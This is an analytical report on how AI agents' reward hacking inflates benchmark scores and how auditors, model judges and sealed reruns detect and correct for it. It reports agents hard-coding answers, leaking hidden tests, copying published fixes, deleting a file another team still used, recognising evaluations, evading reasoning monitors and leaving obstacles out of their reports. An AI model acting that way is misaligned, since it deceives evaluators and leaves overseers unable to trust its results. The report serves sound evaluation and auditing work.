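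A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) described a pilot in a blog post, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, that repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking. OpenTools' news item on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports a 98% catch rate for GPT-5 and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A very good auditor could still produce that ratio. One with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would do so if about 3% of runs were hacks.

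Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That fits the formula above, since subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't require knowing which flags are false. The subtraction works only if the false-positive rate was measured for the model doing the audit. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, a Gemini model wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest traces, Qwen Flash 3.5% and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%, all with the same cut-off. On the benchmark with 20 hacks, GPT-5 Nano would flag about 346 honest runs.

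Some honest failures are also easy to mistake for hacks, because the agent can leave half-working code that resembles a trick. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore reports false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and finds that a more capable monitor is better at distinguishing failure from hacking. Auditors mainly need the false-alarm rate on successes to correct a score, but they need both rates to estimate how often agents hack.

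A model judge can miss reward hacking if it accepts the agent's view of events. METR used model reviewers to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose trace it was reading.

### EvilGenie's comparison of detectors

EvilGenie compares several detectors on the same runs. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and gave the agent a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agent could edit any of these files, so it could hard-code answers or change the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro had ten minutes per problem.

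A program flagged any change to the test files. A second check flagged submissions that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Model judges read the problem and the final solution but did not see the tests. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

The program flagged six runs for edited files, all by Gemini, but none of the edits raised a score. In five runs, the agent deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it changed the script and removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the solution was also correct under the original script.

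Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed the held-out tests. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning partial solutions that happen to work on many inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow for a large held-out test and one missed an edge case. The study's tables list 14 hacks in total, so the held-out tests had 50% precision and 50% recall. Three of the seven hacks they missed also failed the visible tests and earned nothing, so the misses inflated scores less than the recall suggests.

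Gabor and colleagues scored model judges on the 308 Codex and Claude Code runs. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known hack and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. The researchers conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add very little.

The evidence for the judges' recall is thin because those 308 runs contain only four hacks on problems with sound tests. A judge that missed a third of such hacks would still catch all four about 20% of the time. People also spot-checked only some of the unflagged runs, so a hack that escaped every detector might not be counted as a miss. If problems with unsound tests are included, nine of GPT-5's 12 flags were correct, though it wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest runs.

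Held-out tests added little in EvilGenie but revealed large gaps in SpecBench, because the two benchmarks hide different kinds of test. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones. They catch a program that has memorised particular inputs, but a faulty method that works on the whole pool passes both sets, as three of Claude Code's heuristics did. SpecBench's hidden tests combine features, so they also catch programs that are unfinished but involve no reward hacking.

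The judges also had an easier task in EvilGenie. A contest solution is usually one short file that a model can check against the problem statement, while some SpecBench programs run to tens of thousands of lines. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found that judges performed substantially worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

### Checking a judge on its own benchmark

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect's verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science traces:

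| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Genuine derivation | 2 | 10 |
| Recalled without tools (out of scope) | 0 | 3 |

Of the 31 answers HackDetect flagged, 29 were copied, a precision of 0.94. It caught 29 of the 38 copied answers, a recall of 0.76. Precision is this high largely because copied answers outnumber genuine ones by about three to one in the sample. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine derivations, a false-positive rate of 17%. With the same error rates on a benchmark where only 5% of runs involved copying, its precision would be about 0.19.

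On Frontier Science itself, missed hacks matter more. HackDetect flagged 67.0% of passing runs, but the formula for the share of hacks gives (0.670 − 0.167) / (0.763 − 0.167), or about 84%. This correction would lower GPT-5.5's pass rate after disqualification from 20.6% to roughly 11%. The correction is rough because the false-positive rate comes from only 12 runs.

The 17% false-alarm rate can't apply to every benchmark. HackDetect flagged none of the 300 traces from Tencent's internal coding suite Hy-SWE Max, where that rate would have produced about 50 false alarms. It also agreed with all 21 human labels on a set of MLS-Bench traces, including some in which the agent read a hidden file but did not use it. These results suggest that false alarms are uncommon on coding and machine-learning tasks, although 21 correct verdicts out of 21 are still compatible with an error rate of about 13%.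 Auditors need to check a judge's accuracy again when they use it on a new benchmark.

An audit's accuracy also depends on how hacking is defined. On PostTrainBench, the judge that Shi and colleagues used flagged 23 runs, while the benchmark's auditors ruled only 11 runs to be cheating. At least 12 of the judge's flags are therefore false alarms under the auditors' definition, although some of them are correct under the judge's wider rules.

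Shi and colleagues put each question to the judge three times and took the majority answer, and a program checked that every passage the judge quoted was in the trace. Rescoring the runs changed scores by a median of 0.04 with the same judge model and 0.08 with a different one. These figures cover all of the study's measures of research practice and show that the judge is fairly consistent, but it could still be inaccurate if it repeats the same mistake.

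CAISI used models to review transcripts and humans to confirm what the models flagged. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes giving the models a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, the trace, the original score and the intended solution. Several models each rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted an average of 5 or more as a detection. A case that only one of three reviewers recognised could therefore go uncounted, since ratings of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7. The human check removes false alarms but can't recover hacks that the models missed.

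Other audits also accept missing some hacks to avoid false accusations. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* requires a majority of three votes to flag an unclear case that goes to a judge, and treats a split as clean. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a joint paper by CAISI, AISI and other evaluators recommends designing and validating a trace scanner in repeated rounds.

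### Tests that reject correct work

Audits for reward hacking look for undeserved passes. Faulty tests can also reject correct work, which lowers the score and may push agents towards hacking.

Nine EvilGenie problems have tests that reject correct answers. In one problem, any positive whole number paired with 1 is correct for the input 1, but the test accepts only 20250126 paired with 1. An agent can hardly pass without copying that number from the visible tests. The three agents hacked 9 of their 27 runs on these nine problems, compared with 5 of 435 on the rest. Disqualifying those nine hacked runs would follow the rules, but it could mark an agent as failing a problem it had understood and solved.

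OpenAI's audits suggest that faulty tests are common in code-repair benchmarks. The 59.4% that Buntz cites for SWE-bench Verified is a share of the 138 problems that OpenAI reviewed. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set of 500.

On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's reviewers judged 249 of 731 tasks broken. If those tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 65.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% even in Cursor's sealed rerun, so it must have passed at least 52 of the 249. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too lenient, or if it guesses or remembers a detail that the description leaves out. An auditor therefore can't use the number of broken tasks to work out how many points to add to a score, or whether to add any.

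*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* looks for both scores that are too high and scores that are too low. Its researchers ran five agent configurations on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, then ran the benchmark's own grader again on the saved outputs. Some recorded passes scored zero the second time. The method can also restore credit when a run produced the right values but failed only on packaging, such as the file format.

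Of the 84 recorded passes, 19 (22.6%) met all four of the study's requirements: the grader had to reproduce the pass, the answer had to come from traceable work, the agent had to make no serious false claim about its result, and five repeated runs had to stay in the same score band. These requirements are much stricter than a test for hacking, because an honest agent that passes four times out of five fails the last one. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met all four, and unstable results were the main reason for failure.

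### Getting to a net figure

The SWE-bench re-grades covered only passes, and the human reviews of web tasks covered only failures, so each could move scores in only one direction. To estimate the net error, an auditor has to sample both passes and failures and apply the same standard of evidence to each.

Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks, a score of 60%. Reviewers check 50 random passes and find that 5 were undeserved, then check 50 random failures and find that 4 were correct work. Scaled up, that is 30 undeserved passes and 16 wrongly failed runs:

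300 − 30 + 16 = 286, or 57.2%

Reviewing only the passes would have given 54.0%, and reviewing only the failures would have given 63.2%. With samples this small, the net figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the review can't show whether the reported 60% was too high or too low. Reviewing all 500 runs would remove the sampling error but not the reviewers' mistakes. An auditor can estimate those by having a second group review some of the runs independently.

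A pass should count as undeserved if the agent would have failed without the shortcut or with a better test, not merely because it took a shortcut.

Some tests require details that only the published fix reveals, so an agent rerun without access to that fix can fail them even when its solution is correct. Auditors can then mistake the effect of faulty tests for inflation. They can separate the two errors by repairing the tests first, then running the agent on the repaired tasks with and without access to the fix.

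## What re-scored results say about capability

Most readers take a benchmark score of 80% to mean that an agent can do about 80% of the work of that kind. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes several steps:

1. The grader accepted the agent's result on 80% of the tasks.
2. The agent therefore did 80% of the tasks correctly.
3. It did them by using the skill that the benchmark claims to test.
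4. The tasks are a fair sample of a wider kind of work.
5. The agent would therefore succeed at about 80% of new tasks of that kind.

When a grader accepts wrong work, a pass doesn't show that the agent completed the task. Codex's lookup table, for example, passed as a C compiler. A copied fix does repair the bug, but the pass doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the repair itself. Re-scoring tries to correct for both problems, but evaluators disagree about how to count a run that used a shortcut, and their choice can change the result enormously.

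### One model with three time horizons

The most striking example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in mid-2026. METR reports an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task on which the agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

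METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

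The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where t is the human time, H is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the success rate is one half.

A modest change in the success rate can change H a lot. Suppose an agent passes 40% of eight-hour tasks and k is 1, which gives a horizon of 5.3 hours. If the evaluator counts some disputed runs as successes and the rate rises to 60%, the horizon becomes 12 hours. On a flatter curve, with k at 0.5, the same change raises the horizon from 3.6 hours to 18. Shortcuts can also flatten the curve, because a shortcut may work as well on a long task as on a short one.

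When METR (2026) tested Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Runs with a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
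|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which runs the reviewers recognise as cheating and how they count them. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on these tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often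 a model cheats, so an evaluator could get a different horizon by rewording an instruction.

The figure of 11.3 hours is too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and too high if the reviewers missed some cheating. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't cover either error, because METR calculated it after deciding how to count the runs.

Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be indistinguishable from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of every model METR had measured. Based on benchmark results that OpenAI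 had shared and the long-term trend, METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models.

In November, METR published its next round of results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a run that includes a cheating attempt.

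### Failure, missing evidence or a skill of its own?

METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, and the simplest argument for this is that the agent didn't do the task. A user who asked for a C compiler can't compile new programs with a table of stored outputs. Misunderstanding usually doesn't explain the cheating either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code even though they showed that they knew this went against users' intentions and disavowed such strategies when asked.

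The argument is weaker for looked-up answers, because a copied fix does repair the bug. Such a run provides no evidence about whether the agent can fix new bugs, and counting it as a failure wrongly treats that lack of evidence as evidence of inability.

The main objection to METR's rule of counting shortcuts as failures is that the score then depends on an agent's habits as well as its ability. For example, an instruction not to cheat raised Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes on Dreadnode's challenges from 8 to 20. This matters most when evaluators use the score to decide whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. An agent that prefers shortcuts could appear less capable than it is, and the evaluators could then apply weaker safeguards than it needs.

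Crediting the agent with those tasks instead would mean guessing that it could have solved them without cheating. On three of the cryptography challenges, models that had passed by cheating almost never passed without it. An evaluator can find out whether the agent can solve a task without the shortcut by closing it and running the task again, as Cursor did. METR's three figures for Sol all use the same runs, so none of them shows what the model would have done with the shortcuts closed.

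Finding a shortcut also takes skill. Sol had to work out how the grading operated and then write submissions that leaked the hidden tests. An agent that can do this might also get around the security controls on a company's systems. But the time horizon doesn't measure this skill, because METR's human times are for the intended work. Copying a hidden file may take five minutes whether the task is meant to take one hour or twenty. A horizon of 270 hours therefore doesn't show that Sol can do 270-hour tasks, or that it can find shortcuts that would take a person 270 hours to find. To measure this skill, an evaluator would need tasks where the goal is to break the grader, and data on how long people take to do them.

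The different scores answer different questions. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the first and last scores in this table are Jain's and the other two follow from his audit:

| Treatment of shortcuts | Question the score answers | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as successes | How often does the grader accept the agent's result under these conditions? | 87.1% |
| Counted as failures | How often does the agent pass by its own work when a shortcut is available? | About 32% |
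| Shortcut passes discarded | How often does the agent pass in the remaining runs? | About 71% |
| Shortcuts closed, tasks repeated | How often can the agent pass without them? | 73.0% |

Anyone choosing an agent to fix new bugs should use the last score, since new bugs have no published fix to copy. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise the agent also needs to know that it passed by copying in about 55% of runs. The first score is useful mainly to people who will give the agent the same access and don't care where its answers come from.

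Discarding the shortcut passes comes close to the sealed score here, but for Sol it removed the most informative tasks.

### Progress and rankings

If two agents' scores are inflated by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. A comparison is wrong only by the difference between the two inflations. Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, where Jain ran 18 combinations of model and effort setting with and without the restrictions, show how large that difference can be:

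| Comparison | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, both at maximum effort | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |
| Gain from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, both at high effort | 7.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Gain from raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort | 8.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Gain from raising GPT-5.5 from medium to extra-high effort | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
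| Composer 2.5's lead over GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort | 0.2 points | −3.6 points |

At maximum effort, about 60% of the apparent progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 disappears in the sealed harness. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points there and Opus 4.6 lost 0.3, which shrinks the gain by 8.8 points. The remaining 6 points are consistent with real progress. Most of them came with Opus 4.7, since the sealed scores were 76.1% for Opus 4.6, 80.5% for Opus 4.7 and 82.0% for Opus 4.8. Jain gives no margins of error, and the last step, of 1.6 points, is small enough to be chance.

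Higher effort uses more computation, so how much it improves results matters to anyone paying for the model. In the standard harness, maximum effort appears to add 8 points to Opus 4.8's score, but much of that gain seems to come from the model trying harder to find published fixes. On new bugs, a customer could expect a gain closer to 3 points.

Composer 2.5 falls from ninth place among the 18 settings to last. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from fifteenth to eighth without its score improving. Opus 4.8 at its two highest settings and Opus 4.7 at maximum effort keep the top three places in the same order. Many of the settings in the middle are within a point of each other, so their exact ranks mean little in either harness, but Composer's fall is too large to be explained by such small differences.

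The sealed differences are also inexact measures of progress. The 6-point difference would understate the improvement from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 if the newer model made better use of the legitimate help that sealing removes. It could overstate the improvement if some copying continued.

METR's chart of time horizons measures progress over several years. Errors that affect every model equally have little effect on that measurement, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

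Cheating rates differ widely between models. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that pace, the 24-fold difference between Sol's lowest and highest horizons equals about 18 months of progress. One such model would have little effect on a trend covering several years, but it could determine whether progress in the latest few months appears to have sped up or stalled.

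### Do stronger models inflate their scores more?

Jain found the largest drops in newer models, whereas SpecBench found a larger gap between visible and held-out tests in weaker models. The two results measure different things, so they don't conflict.

On SpecBench, almost every agent passes nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between an agent's visible and held-out pass rates is close to the share of held-out tests it fails. An agent that passes half the held-out tests has a gap of about 50 points, and one that passes 80% has a gap of about 20, even if neither took a shortcut. Weaker agents fail more held-out tests, so the gap should shrink as models improve.

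Jain's drop measures how many passes an agent loses when it can no longer reach the published fix. An agent loses passes only if it had looked for the fix and found it. A more capable agent is better at finding the fix but can also repair more bugs itself, so its drop can be larger or smaller than a less capable agent's.

It grew between Opus 4.6 and 4.8 but shrank slightly between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from 3.5 points to 2.6 at high effort. Jain notes that the GPT models don't show the same escalation.

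A tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 gives further evidence that the trend isn't uniform. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
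| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a much lower cheating rate than the older Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models have lower rates than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In June, OpenAI's Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model, and by December another OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test. The METR and Gray Swan tests are too different to compare directly, but together these results make it hard to claim that each new generation cheats more.

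The individual rates are imprecise. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and five repeats of the same scenario provide less information than five different scenarios would. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be explained by this imprecision. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

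Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking covers more than inflated scores. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software components and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This ignored the purpose of the task and could cause real damage, but it is little evidence of how the same agent got its score on a coding benchmark. Gray Swan's rates, like CheatBench's, can't be converted into points to subtract from a score.

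A low rate may also have more than one cause. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, OpenAI's developers reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, and similarly warned that far less visible misbehaviour in a later model could mean the model had learned to avoid detection. Both observations are reasons to check GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate in ordinary use, though neither shows that it is misleading.

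### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Removing the shortcuts still leaves the fourth step of the inference, which goes from benchmark tasks to a wider kind of work. METR warns that its tasks, unlike most professional work, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In follow-up research, it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

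OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. An agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours, the lowest of METR's three figures for Sol, should by definition pass more than half of the tasks in either group. Even that figure is therefore much higher than these results would suggest, although OpenAI's staff presumably had newer models than Sol by October.

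In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as evidence that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He attributes much of the difference to how benchmarks are built, since work that a program can grade tends to be more clear-cut than ordinary work, even within computer science.

Part of the difference may come from how METR and OpenAI estimate human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would finish sooner. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, a task it rates at four hours could be much longer by METR's measure, and the two sets of results would be closer than they look. The success criteria also differ, so the comparison can't show how large the remaining gap is.

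Agents' success rates in OpenAI's results varied widely by kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November update suggests that models also struggle with tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that its staff found none of the designs useful. These weaknesses are not score inflation caused by shortcuts, and a sealed rerun would not reveal them. An honest score of 73% on old bugs in public projects measures performance only on that kind of task.

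### What to publish with a score

Readers can choose between the possible corrections only if evaluators publish what they did. CAISI's recommendations and the audits point to five things that a report on an agent's score should contain.

CAISI wants benchmark developers to document what network access and tools an agent should have, so that different evaluators run the same test. If this documentation is public, other researchers can propose changes when they discover a new loophole, and evaluators can briefly note when they depart from it.

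CAISI recommends that prompts state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". Its old prompt for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up more information about a server's flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the server's source code. The new prompt allows the source code and forbids published analyses and exploits. It also requires the agent to use the flaw described in the task, so an agent that merely crashes the server fails. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's review of the traces.

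The developers of SWE-bench store the traces of runs submitted to its leaderboard. After someone discovered that agents could read later fixes in the project history, other researchers used those traces to check how much this had affected the rankings. Evaluators who want to keep their tasks private can publish traces for a representative part of the benchmark. CAISI suggests that those who can't share any traces should at least describe their settings and how they checked for cheating.

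CAISI suggests finding and discarding flagged runs by hand when they are rare, and adding an automatic judge that marks them as failures when they are common. The two treatments give almost the same score only when few runs are affected. If an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs and 10 of the passes break a rule, failing those 10 gives 59.0% and discarding them gives 59.6%. For Sol, failing the flagged runs gave 11.3 hours and discarding them gave 71. A report should therefore state which treatment was used, how many runs it affected and how accurate the detector was.

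Readers need both the original and corrected scores to see how often the agent took a shortcut and what it could do without one. The original score counts every result the grader accepted, and the corrected score counts only those that remain after correction. If the evaluator repeated the tasks with the shortcuts closed, that result belongs beside both scores.

Cursor's report on Opus 4.8 meets some of these standards. Jain describes the sealed harness and gives both scores, which is enough to recalculate rankings. He doesn't give the wording of the agents' instructions, shows only short excerpts from the traces, and leaves out the error rates of the automatic review. Without those rates, readers can't tell how accurate the review was when it attributed 63% of passes to copying.

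Developers publish much of their own evidence in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and safety measures. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gave near-perfect results on Cybench without a check of the traces. By November 2026, developers were disclosing more about how their models behave. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This gives evaluators a reason to rely on the trace rather than the agent's summary. But to learn how many points a model's tendencies added to a particular score, readers need the original and corrected scores for the same benchmark.

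METR's summary of the Sol evaluation comes closer. It defines cheating, gives the result under each treatment and explains why none is reliable, though it doesn't state how many runs were affected. It discloses that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.
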